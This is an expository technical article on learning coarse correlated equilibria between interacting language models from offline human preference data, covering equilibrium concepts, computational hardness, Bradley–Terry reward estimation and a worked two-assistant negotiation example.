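# Learning coarse correlated equilibria between language models from offline preference data

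## The game, the equilibrium and the exploitability gap

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint rule for how several models behave, under which no single model would gain by committing to a different behaviour on its own. The problem is to learn such a rule for interacting language models that each have their own goal, using only a fixed dataset of human preferences. The dataset records which of two outcomes people preferred, with a separate judgement for each model.

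Most preference training deals with one model at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and train the model to score well on it. This assumes that the value of a response doesn't depend on what another model does. The assumption fails when two assistants bargain for two customers, because a firm demand does well against an opponent that yields easily and badly against an equally firm one.

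The literature on the many-model version is small and recent. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what preference data must contain for an equilibrium to be found from it. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) adds an attacker who tampers with part of the data. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows that penalizing departures from a known starting model can replace the explicit corrections for sparse data that earlier methods relied on.

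### Players, responses and preference records

Chen and Zhang use the simplest version of the game, in which the m players are language models. A prompt x is drawn from a distribution ρ, and each player i chooses a response $a_i$ from a finite set without seeing the others' choices. The responses form a joint outcome $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$, and player i receives a reward $r_i(x, a)$ between 0 and 1. The round then ends, and nothing carries over to the next prompt.

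Player i's reward depends on the whole outcome, including the parts player i did not choose. The game is general-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not be another's loss. Zhang et al. and Nika et al. study a longer version, the Markov game, in which play runs for H steps and each joint move changes the situation the players face next. When H = 1, this is the one-round game.

A joint policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ of each joint outcome $a$ for each prompt $x$. Summing over the other players' responses gives player $i$'s marginal policy $\pi_i$, and summing over player $i$'s responses gives the other players' joint policy $\pi_{-i}$. If the players randomise independently, $\pi$ is the product of its marginals and is called a product policy. Any other joint policy is correlated. To carry out a correlated policy, the models need a common source of randomness, such as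 a shared random seed or a coordinator that draws a joint outcome and sends each model its own part as a recommendation.

"Offline" means that the learner works from a fixed log and cannot try new prompts or responses, or request more comparisons. Each record in a preference log holds a prompt, two joint outcomes that followed it, and one label per player. Zhang and colleagues write the labels as a vector of m entries, each +1 or −1, where entry i indicates which outcome was better for player i. The labels are noisy, and are usually assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a larger difference in reward makes the better outcome more likely to win the comparison. Chen and Zhang assume a more informative log, with a noisy measurement of each player's reward instead of a label, so preference data need an extra estimation step before their theorems apply.

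### Two assistants in a negotiation

In the small example used throughout, two assistants negotiate for two users over a single prompt. Each can concede (C) or insist (I), and outcomes list assistant 1's choice first.

| | Assistant 2 concedes | Assistant 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 concedes | CC: 0.6 / 0.6 | CI: 0.2 / 0.9 |
| Assistant 1 insists | IC: 0.9 / 0.2 | II: 0 / 0 |

Both sides do fairly well if they both concede. One side does even better if it insists and the other concedes, but if both insist, the talks collapse. Game theorists call this game Chicken.

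Suppose one record in the log compares CC with IC, in that order. Assistant 1 does better in IC and assistant 2 does better in CC, so the most likely label vector is (−1, +1), where +1 marks a preference for the outcome listed first. A single record can therefore contain opposite labels for the same pair without either being wrong.

### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which no player can raise its expected reward by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The negotiation has three such equilibria. IC is one, because assistant 1 would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 by conceding and assistant 2 would fall from 0.2 to 0 by insisting. CI is another, with the roles reversed. In the third, both assistants randomise. If the opponent concedes with probability p, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.4p for conceding and 0.9p for insisting,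 and the two are equal at p = 0.4. When both assistants concede with that probability, each earns 0.36 on average, and the talks collapse 36 per cent of the time. If the assistants cannot coordinate, this is the only equilibrium that treats the two users alike, and its combined reward is 0.72, compared with 1.1 in IC or CI.

A correlated equilibrium lets the players coordinate. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* describes it using a trusted intermediary, who draws a joint outcome from π and privately tells each player its own part. The policy π is a correlated equilibrium if no player, after hearing its recommendation and inferring what it can about the others, would prefer to do something else.

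The coarse version gives a deviating player less information. It must decide whether to follow the coordinator before any recommendation arrives, and if it opts out it receives none. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* writes the resulting behaviour out exactly. If player i switches to a policy $\pi_i'$, the probability of its playing $b_i$ while the others play $a_{-i}$ is

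$$(\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i})(b_i, a_{-i} \mid x) = \pi_i'(b_i \mid x) \sum_{a_i} \pi(a_i, a_{-i} \mid x).$$

The other players still follow π, and their responses remain correlated with each other, but the deviator's response is now independent of theirs. A joint policy is a CCE if no player can raise its expected reward by deviating in this way.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE. The first holds because recommendations in a Nash equilibrium are independent, so a player learns nothing about the others' actions from its own recommendation. The second holds because a player who cannot gain by switching actions after seeing its recommendation also cannot gain by ignoring the recommendation and playing a fixed action. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) states the same ordering for games with many steps.

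In the negotiation, correlated equilibria and CCEs are the same. Each player has only two responses, so committing to "always insist" changes a player's behaviour only when the recommendation was to concede, and both conditions reduce to the same inequality. Neely (2013), in *A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games*, gives a game where they differ, with three actions for player 1 and two for player 2. Its only correlated equilibrium, which is also its only Nash equilibrium, has payoffs of 3.5 and 2.4. It has infinitely many CCEs, including one with payoffs of 3.5 and 9.3. In that CCE, when player 1 is told to play its first action, it can infer that player 2 is also playing its first action, and it could raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by switching to its second. This doesn't violate the CCE condition, because no action chosen in advance gives player 1 more than 3.5 on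 average. A player in a CCE may therefore gain by deviating after it sees its recommendation.

### Why Nash equilibria are hard to compute

Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem and gives no fast way to find one. Finding one cannot be NP-complete in the usual sense because, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, NP is a class of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

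The right class is PPAD, which contains search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by an argument about paths in a huge directed graph. Each node has at most one incoming edge and one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of paths and cycles. Given one end of a path, the solver must find another end. One must exist, but the path may be exponentially long, and the solver has only a small program that computes a node's neighbours. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class.

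*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The first version of the result needed four players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extended it to two-player games. The hardness is conditional because nobody has proved that PPAD problems need exponential time.

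Finding an approximate equilibrium is still PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, for any fixed error below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium. The result assumes PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that the path-following problem takes nearly exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported refuting the better-known Exponential Time Hypothesis with faster algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT. Deng and colleagues point out that those algorithms do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because its original wording already allows for savings of that size.

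The amount of data needed is a separate obstacle. Song and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes a number of queries exponential in the number of players, even when the learner can query the payoffs of any joint outcome, each player has only two actions and there is no noise. Finding a CCE takes only polynomially many queries.

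### Why a CCE is easier, and where that stops

A CCE is easier to compute because its conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint outcomes. In the negotiation, take assistant 1 and the commitment to insist always. Where π would have produced CC, the switch produces IC and gains 0.3. Where π would have produced CI, the switch produces II and loses 0.2. Where assistant 1 was going to insist anyway, nothing changes. The condition is therefore

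$$0.3\,\pi(CC) \le 0.2\,\pi(CI).$$

By the same reasoning, committing to always concede gives $0.2\,\pi(II) \le 0.3\,\pi(IC)$, and assistant 2 has the same two inequalities with the roles swapped. Any point that satisfies all four inequalities is a CCE, and linear programming finds one quickly. A Nash equilibrium must also be a product policy, which makes the problem nonconvex, as Neely notes.

A linear program can also find the CCE that maximises the players' total payoff, and *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) sets up this program. In the negotiation, this CCE puts probability 1/4 on CC and 3/8 on each of IC and CI. Each assistant then earns 0.5625, compared with 0.36 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

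The program becomes impractical as players are added, because it needs one variable for every joint outcome. Three models with a thousand candidate responses each already have a billion joint outcomes, so practical methods use repeated play, which avoids storing the full table of probabilities. Finding a CCE with a high total payoff is also harder than finding any CCE. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) shows that in many-player games with a compact description, it is NP-hard to find a CCE whose total payoff beats that of the worst one.

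Correlated equilibria, the finer notion, are easy to compute when players pick from a manageable list of actions. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that computing even an approximate one is PPAD-complete when players instead choose points from regions bounded by linear constraints. Their theorem does not cover coarse correlated equilibria.

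Nika and colleagues turned to the CCE because their two procedures for approximating a Nash equilibrium have error bounds but are not computationally feasible. They obtain an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time only after relaxing the goal to a CCE. Chen and Zhang prove a faster statistical rate for Nash equilibria, but their procedure requires an oracle that solves the game exactly.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

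An algorithm with finite data and finite time will not land exactly on an equilibrium, so the theorems bound how far off it is. Write $R_i(\pi; x)$ for player i's expected reward under π at prompt x. The exploitability gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} R_i(\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}; x) - R_i(\pi; x)\Big].$$

For each player, the bracket compares its best payoff from committing to another policy with its payoff from following π. The sum is called the Nash gap when π is a product policy and the CCE gap when π may be correlated. Without a penalty term, some single response always attains the maximum, so in the negotiation it is enough to check "always concede" and "always insist".

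In an even mix of IC and CI, a coordinator flips a coin to decide which assistant insists and which concedes. Each assistant averages (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. An assistant that opts out faces an opponent that concedes half the time, so insisting yields 0.45 on average and conceding yields 0.40. Both are below 0.55, so the mix is a CCE.

Adding mutual concession, so that IC, CI and CC each occur a third of the time, raises the payoff slightly, to 1.7/3, or about 0.567. But because the opponent now concedes two times in three, always insisting would yield 0.6. Each assistant could therefore gain about 0.033 by opting out, and the gap is about 0.067.

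If the assistants in the coin-flip example each insist half the time but choose independently, without the shared coin, all four outcomes become equally likely, including collapse, and the payoff drops to 0.425. Always insisting would still yield 0.45, because the opponent still insists half the time, so each assistant now gains 0.025 by deviating. This policy is therefore not an equilibrium, even though it has the same marginals as the coin-flip policy. Computing a CCE and then deploying each model separately with its own marginal removes the correlation that made the joint policy an equilibrium.

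### When the terms have different signs

For the coin flip, each player's term in the gap is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the gap, which is meant to measure the gain from deviating, is −0.20. Zhang and colleagues remark that their gap is never negative. This holds for product policies because a player can always "deviate" to the policy it already has, so the maximum is at least its current reward. Under a correlated policy, switching to its own marginal can lower a player's reward because its actions are no longer coordinated with the other player's. In the coin flip, an assistant that leaves the coordinator and copies its own marginal gets 0.425, the payoff without the coin, and loses 0.125.

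Positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose the coordinator chooses IC with probability 0.60, CC with 0.25 and CI with 0.15. Assistant 1 earns 0.72 and would earn 0.765 by always insisting, so its term is +0.045. Assistant 2 earns 0.405 and would earn 0.36 by committing to either action, so its term is −0.045. The gap is therefore zero, but the policy is not a CCE because Assistant 1 would gain by always insisting.

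Song and colleagues avoid this cancellation problem by defining an approximate CCE using the largest term instead of the sum. Chen and Zhang report the sum, but their proof bounds each player's term separately before adding the bounds, so every player's possible gain is small whenever the theorem's bound is small. Someone who measures the gap directly and reports only the total could still miss a large gain for one player. The average over prompts can also be small when a player has a large gain on a rare prompt.

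### The gap with a KL penalty

Chen and Zhang measure the gap in a modified game. Each player has a reference policy $\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$, in practice the model it started from, and pays for moving away from it. Player i's value becomes

$$V_i^{\pi}(x) = R_i(\pi; x) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The regularisation parameter η divides the penalty, so a large η means a weak pull towards the reference. The regularised gap has the same form as before, with V in place of R on both sides of the comparison.

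The penalty depends only on each player's marginal policy, so it doesn't restrict how the players' actions are correlated. If both reference policies concede half the time, the penalty for the coin-flip policy is zero, even though that policy never produces CC or II and the reference policies produce each of those outcomes a quarter of the time.

The penalty also applies to a deviating player, so a small gap in the regularised game can hide a larger gain from deviating without the penalty. In the negotiation without the coin, each assistant could gain 0.025 by always insisting. Always insisting has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, from an even reference policy, so with η = 1 the penalty far exceeds the gain. The best deviation in the regularised game is then to insist about 51 per cent of the time, for a net gain of roughly 0.0003. With η = 20, it is to insist about 73 per cent of the time,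 for a net gain of 0.006. The net gain approaches 0.025 only as η grows without limit.

Always giving a response that the reference model produces with probability p incurs a penalty of ln(1/p)/η. For a long text, p is tiny, so the penalty can be large. A small regularised gap therefore rules out profitable deviations that stay close to the reference model, but it is much weaker evidence against ones that use responses the reference model would hardly ever write.

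## From preference labels to estimated payoffs

The exploitability gap depends on the rewards $r_i$, which a preference log does not contain. A learner has to estimate them from the preference labels, which requires an assumption about how rewards produce labels. Zhang et al. and Nika et al. both assume a separate Bradley–Terry model for each player.

### One likelihood per player

Take a record with prompt $x$, outcomes $a$ and $a'$, and a label $y_i$ that equals +1 if $a$ was better for player i and −1 if $a'$ was. The Bradley–Terry model sets

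$$P(y_i = +1 \mid x, a, a') = \sigma\big(r_i(x,a) - r_i(x,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the rewards are equal, both labels are equally likely. Under this model, the log-odds of a label, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the difference in reward, because the log-odds function is the inverse of σ. In games with H steps, the total reward along each trajectory replaces $r_i$.

Given n records, the learner looks through a class of candidate reward functions for the one that makes player i's labels most probable. It maximises the log-likelihood

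$$\ell_i(f) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \sigma\Big(y_{k,i}\,\big[f(x_k,a_k) - f(x_k,a'_k)\big]\Big).$$

A term is close to zero when f scores the preferred outcome far above the other and strongly negative when f scores it far below. Player i's labels depend only on $r_i$, so the fit splits into m separate problems, one per player. Correlated mistakes by two annotators on the same record don't bias the fit, because each likelihood uses only one player's labels.

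For four outcomes, f can be a table of numbers. For long texts it needs more structure, and both papers assume that rewards are linear, $r_i(x,a) = \langle \phi(x,a), \theta_i\rangle$, with a known feature vector φ and unknown weights $\theta_i$. As Nika and colleagues note, maximum likelihood then becomes ordinary logistic regression, and its input is the difference between the two outcomes' features. Labels on one pair now help to predict labels on other pairs with similar feature differences. In return, the true rewards must really be linear in the chosen features. (Nika and colleagues use a trimmed version of the estimator, because an attacker may have corrupted some labels.)

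### Small differences give nearly random labels

In the negotiation, assistant 1 earns 0.9 in IC and 0.6 in CC. Since σ(0.3) = 0.574, annotators judging for user 1 prefer IC only 57 per cent of the time. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, annotators would prefer even the best possible outcome to the worst only 73 per cent of the time.

If N annotators judge the same pair and a share $\hat p$ of them prefer the first outcome, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward difference is $\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N p(1-p)}$. Estimating the difference between IC and CC with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons. With only 50, the chance that the better outcome fails to win a majority is more than one in six.

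Errors of 0.1 are large enough to change the computed equilibrium. Both coefficients in assistant 1's condition $0.3\,\pi(CC) \le 0.2\,\pi(CI)$ are reward differences. If the learner underestimates the first by one standard error and overestimates the second by the same amount, the condition becomes $0.2\,\pi(CC) \le 0.3\,\pi(CI)$. If the same errors occur for assistant 2, the policy that plays IC, CI and CC a third of the time each wrongly passes as a CCE.

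### Shifts that the labels leave open

Adding a constant to all of player i's rewards for a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so it doesn't change the label probabilities either. The constant therefore can't be estimated, however much data there is. The equilibrium doesn't change under this shift or under a much larger family of shifts.

Let $b_i(x, a_{-i})$ be any function of the prompt and the other players' responses, and replace $r_i$ by $r_i + b_i$. Player i's term in the gap compares its reward under π with its reward under $\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}$. The others' responses have the same distribution, $\pi_{-i}$, in both cases, so

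$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[b_i(x,a_{-i})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[b_i(x,a_{-i})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}}\big[b_i(x,a_{-i})\big].$$

The shift adds the same amount to both sides, so it cancels. It also leaves the KL penalty unchanged, so the CCE gap of every joint policy stays the same with or without regularisation. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact in repeated play, where a player's regret doesn't change if all its actions gain the same amount in a given round.

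The equilibrium conditions depend only on payoff differences between two responses of one player while the other players' responses stay fixed. Assistant 1's conditions compare IC with CC and CI with II. They do not use the comparison of CC with CI, where only Assistant 2's response changes.

That comparison does matter for choosing among equilibria. Subtracting 0.6 from each assistant's reward whenever its opponent concedes leaves every CCE a CCE, but CC is now worth 0 to both assistants, while IC and CI each have a combined reward of 0.5. The CCE with the highest combined reward put probability 1/4 on mutual concession before the shift, and the best ones put none on it afterward. Comparing only a player's own alternatives is therefore enough to find an equilibrium, but not to determine whether it is a good one.

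Labels on whole trajectories depend only on the total reward, so many ways of dividing it among the steps can fit the labels equally well. Zhang and colleagues found that the rewards learned by plain maximum likelihood were "sparse and spiky", which made them hard for standard reinforcement learning algorithms to use. They added a penalty on the squared difference between predicted rewards at neighbouring steps, partly to stop the model from assigning all the reward to the final step.

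### Changes of scale, and labels that reveal only order

Multiplying all of player i's rewards by a positive constant β is also fairly harmless. It multiplies both sides of each of that player's equilibrium conditions by β, so the unregularised equilibria don't change. In the regularised game, it has the same effect on that player's incentives as multiplying η by β, which weakens the pull towards the reference policy if β > 1 and strengthens it if β < 1.

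Scaling a player's rewards by a factor that varies with the others' responses can change which distributions are CCEs. Suppose assistant 1's rewards are half as large whenever assistant 2 insists, so that CI is worth 0.1 and II is still worth 0. Assistant 1 still ranks the outcomes IC, CC, CI, II, but its condition is now $0.3\,\pi(CC) \le 0.1\,\pi(CI)$. The distribution with probability 1/4 on CC and 3/8 on each of IC and CI, which was a CCE under the original rewards, violates this condition because 0.075 exceeds 0.0375. In a CCE, a player may gain by deviating against some responses, as long as its average gain over all responses is not positive. That average depends on the relative sizes of the gains and losses, which the order of the outcomes doesn't determine.

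*Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) examines what follows if comparisons reveal only how actions rank. The games have continuous action sets, and each player can ask which of two of its own actions is better when the other players' actions are fixed. Two games are indistinguishable if every such question has the same answer in both.

External regret, which standard equilibrium algorithms reduce, can differ between games that preferences cannot distinguish. In Barakat's example, player i picks $x_i$ between 0 and 1 and incurs a cost of $2 - x_j + x_i(1 - 2x_j)$. Player i always plays 1, while its opponent alternates between 0 and 1. Its total cost over two rounds is 3 + 0 = 3, and any fixed action y would also have cost (2 + y) + (1 − y) = 3, so its regret is zero. Replacing the cost with its exponential preserves every comparison, but the total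 over two rounds becomes $e^3 + 1 \approx 21.1$, while always playing 0 would have cost $e^2 + e \approx 10.1$. Regret now grows by about 5.5 per round, although the play and the preferences are the same. The CCEs also differ. If the opponent is indifferent, playing 1 against an opponent who picks 0 or 1 with equal probability is a CCE with the original costs but not with the exponentiated ones.

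Barakat then asks which distributions remain CCEs under every payoff function compatible with the comparisons. The answer is exactly those supported on pure Nash equilibria. Barakat proves this for continuous games with compact action sets, and the central argument is short when each player has finitely many responses. Fix a player i and an alternative response $b_i$, and let $g(a_{-i})$ be player i's average gain from switching to $b_i$ when the others play $a_{-i}$. The CCE condition is

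$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i})\, g(a_{-i}) \le 0.$$

Multiplying player i's rewards by a positive factor $\alpha(a_{-i})$ changes none of its comparisons, but it multiplies each term of the sum by that factor. If $g(a_{-i})$ is positive for any $a_{-i}$ that occurs with positive probability, a large enough factor there makes the sum positive. So a distribution remains a coarse correlated equilibrium under every rescaling only if $g(a_{-i}) \le 0$ for every such $a_{-i}$ and every alternative response. Since the alternatives include a best response to each $a_{-i}$, player i must always play a best response. When this holds for all players, every outcome that occurs is a pure Nash equilibrium.

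In the negotiation, only the mixtures of IC and CI, including the coin flip, survive. This rules out the CCE with the highest combined reward and the Nash equilibrium in which both assistants randomise. In a game with no pure Nash equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors, no distribution survives.

The preference logs Zhang and colleagues describe compare whole joint outcomes, so even their order information is richer than the answers Barakat allows. But it still doesn't determine the CCE in general. Halving assistant 1's rewards when assistant 2 insists kept the full ranking of the four outcomes, and taking exponentials preserves every ranking of joint outcomes.

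### How noise carries magnitude

Bradley–Terry labels avoid the problem because annotators disagree with the true order less often when the payoff difference is larger. Annotators for user 1 prefer CI to II 55.0 per cent of the time in the original game and 52.5 per cent in the halved game. Enough comparisons of that pair will distinguish the two games, but it takes about 1,600 to separate the two hypotheses by two standard errors.

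Noisy labels alone aren't enough to estimate how much better one outcome is than another. Barakat also allows annotators who err, but their probability of answering correctly doesn't depend on the size of the difference. Repeating the question therefore shows only which outcome is better and how reliable the annotators are.

Liu and colleagues study the favourable case with rankings of several actions. In their Plackett–Luce model, an annotator picks the top action with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where u is the action's utility, then picks the second from the remaining actions in the same way, and so on. The temperature τ controls the noise. With two actions and τ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Their estimator breaks each ranking into pairs, counts how often each action wins, and inverts the logistic function. The bound on its error contains the factor $\tau(e^{1/\tau}+1)^2$,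 which is about 14 at τ = 1. This factor grows without limit as τ goes to infinity, because very noisy rankings are almost independent of the utilities, and also as τ goes to zero, because nearly noiseless rankings show only the order of the utilities.

The same trade-off appears in the standard error for a single pair. For a true difference of 0.3, the large-sample formula gives:

| Temperature τ | How often annotators prefer the better outcome | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 in reward |
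|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.7% | about 40,000 |
| 1 | 57.4% | about 400 |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | about 20 |
| 0.02 | more than 99.9999% | about 130,000 |

Fairly decisive annotators are the most useful. At τ = 0.02 the learner would learn the order almost immediately, but it would need some of the rare reversals to estimate the size of the difference.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the utilities can change arbitrarily from round to round and annotators rank by the current ones, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret vanishes when τ is 0.1 or less. The learner has no time to collect repeated labels before the utilities change. An offline log avoids this problem because the reward of a joint outcome is fixed, so a learner can pool all the labels on it. Repeated games where every player updates slowly also avoid it, and Liu and colleagues obtain an approximate CCE from rankings alone in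 that setting.

They remark that in the game setting an equilibrium can be computed even as τ tends to zero. This doesn't contradict Barakat, because the utilities in their games are expected payoffs against opponents who randomise. Ranking expected payoffs means choosing between gambles, and the relative sizes of payoff differences can be recovered from such choices even without noise. In the negotiation, insisting beats conceding exactly when the opponent concedes with probability above 0.4, so a learner that finds this threshold can infer that the two payoff differences are in the ratio 2 to 3. An ordinary preference log contains no choices between gambles, because it compares definite outcomes.

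### What the model assumes about annotators

Estimating reward differences from disagreement rates assumes that labelers' errors follow the logistic curve, with the same temperature for all of a given player's comparisons. Misjudging that temperature by a constant factor only rescales the player's rewards. But if the temperature depends on what the other players did, the rewards are rescaled by amounts that vary with those players' actions, which is harmful.

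Suppose annotators for user 1 find outcomes hard to judge when assistant 2 insists, and the log-odds of their labels reflect only half of the true value of CI over II. Maximum likelihood will converge to the halved game, and the learner will reject an equilibrium that it should accept. More data will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Checking the fit may not reveal the error either. The Bradley–Terry model implies that log-odds add up along a chain, so the figure for IC against CC plus the figure for CC against II should equal the figure for IC against II. But labels that follow the halved game will pass this test, because that game is also a consistent table of rewards.

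Pooling annotators also hides how firmly each of them holds a preference. A 57 per cent majority for IC could mean that everyone leans slightly towards it, or that 57 per cent of people firmly prefer IC and 43 per cent firmly prefer CC. If each annotator judges the pair once, the logs look identical in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives the same difference of 0.3. Repeated judgements by the same people would distinguish the two cases.

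Both cases arise because "reward" is used in two senses. The fitted reward measures how reliably annotators choose one outcome over another, but the equilibrium computation treats it as the amount a player gains or loses. Testing whether the two agree requires data beyond binary preference labels.

### From labels to Chen and Zhang's theorem

Nika and colleagues prove their equilibrium bounds directly for preference labels, assuming linear rewards. Chen and Zhang allow any finite class of candidate reward functions that contains the true one, but they fit $\hat r_i$ by least squares to noisy rewards, and a preference log doesn't contain rewards. Let $Z_i(x,a) = \hat r_i(x,a) - r_i(x,a)$ be the estimation error and μ the distribution of logged prompts and outcomes. The only fact about this regression that their proof uses is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error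 $\mathbb{E}_\mu[Z_i^2]$ is at most a constant times $\log(|\mathcal{Q}_i|/\delta)/n$, where $|\mathcal{Q}_i|$ is the number of candidates.

Labels can provide a substitute for that fact. The argument below is a new derivation, not a published theorem. It assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that all true and candidate rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the two outcomes in each record are independent draws from μ given the prompt.

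Replace least squares by maximum likelihood on the pairs. Let $p_i$ be the true probability that player i's label is +1 and $\hat p_i$ the fitted one. A standard result for maximum likelihood over a finite class containing the truth gives, for some constant C,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_i - p_i)^2\big] \le \frac{C \log(|\mathcal{Q}_i|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Next, turn errors in probability into errors in reward. Reward differences lie between −1 and 1, and on that interval the slope of σ never falls below σ(1)(1 − σ(1)), which is about 0.197. An error in the reward difference is therefore at most 1/0.197, or about 5, times the error in probability. Squaring gives a factor of about 26:

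$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z_i(x,a) - Z_i(x,a'))^2\big] \le \frac{26\, C \log(|\mathcal{Q}_i|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bounds differences of errors, while the theorem needs the errors themselves. Let $c_i(x)$ be the average of $Z_i(x,a)$ over logged outcomes for prompt x. For two independent draws, the average squared difference is twice the variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(Z_i(x,a) - c_i(x))^2\big] \le \frac{13\, C \log(|\mathcal{Q}_i|/\delta)}{n}.$$

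The learner doesn't know $c_i(x)$ and doesn't need to. In Chen and Zhang's proof, the estimation error enters player i's term of the gap as

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Z_i(x,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_i^\dagger\times\pi_{-i}}[Z_i(x,a)]$$

plus a smaller squared term, where $\pi_i^\dagger$ is player i's best reply in the estimated game. Subtracting $c_i(x)$ from $Z_i$ changes both expectations by the same amount. The squared term needs one more observation. Chen and Zhang's algorithm weights each response by the exponential of its estimated reward and then normalises, so it would output the same policy if the estimate were $\hat r_i - c_i$. The whole proof therefore goes through for that shifted estimate, whose error is $Z_i - c_i$.

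The statistical part of the bound still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where n now counts comparisons. The slope makes it at most about five times larger, apart from the constants in the two regression bounds. But near a difference of zero the slope is 0.25, and labels compare quite well with noisy ratings. Chen and Zhang's assumption allows ratings with a standard deviation of 1. Estimating one reward difference to within 0.1 would take about 200 such ratings of each outcome, or 400 in total, which is about as many as the comparisons needed for IC and CC.

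The constant is much larger for rewards with a wider range. If rewards ran from 0 to 5, the smallest slope would be 0.0066 and the factor of five would become 150, for the same reason that very decisive annotators are uninformative about the size of reward differences. The independence assumption also matters. If the log only pairs outcomes that resemble each other, small errors on the differences within those pairs can coexist with large errors on the differences between distant outcomes, so the dataset must contain suitable pairs as well as suitable outcomes.

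### Using win probabilities as payoffs

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) do without a reward function in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. They object that the Bradley–Terry model requires transitive preferences, while studies of human choice have found cyclic ones, especially when a dataset pools different groups of people. Suppose annotators prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. The reward differences around this cycle must sum to zero, but the log-odds sum to 3 ln 2. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% preference rate for every pair.

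Ye and colleagues instead fit the probability $P(x, a^1, a^2)$ that annotators prefer response $a^1$ to $a^2$, again by maximum likelihood, and require only that swapping the two responses turns P into 1 − P. Two policies then play a game in which each one's payoff is its probability of winning the comparison, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The two win probabilities add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Its regularised Nash equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same policy. When the KL penalty is negligible, that policy wins at least half the time on average against any competitor. In the circular example, it chooses each of the three responses with equal probability, if the starting model does.

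To support the more general model, Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench. On reasoning tasks, the general model scored 80.7 per cent against 74.2 when built on a small Gemma model, and 94.8 against 87.8 when built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Scores on chat and safety differed by less than two points. They also point out that Bradley–Terry reward models reach only about 70 per cent accuracy in practice. This is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because even the true reward function mispredicts many labels if they are noisy. With rewards between 0 and 1, its accuracy under that model could not exceed 73 per cent.

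The game in this approach has a different purpose from the negotiation. One population of annotators judges single responses, and the second player is a rival version of the same model, added to define "best" when preferences are circular. Ye and colleagues note that the game would split into two separate reward-maximisation problems if the payoff were the log-odds of winning and the Bradley–Terry model held. In the negotiation, the assistants would still interact strategically even if each user's preferences were well-behaved, because each assistant's response affects the value of the other's.

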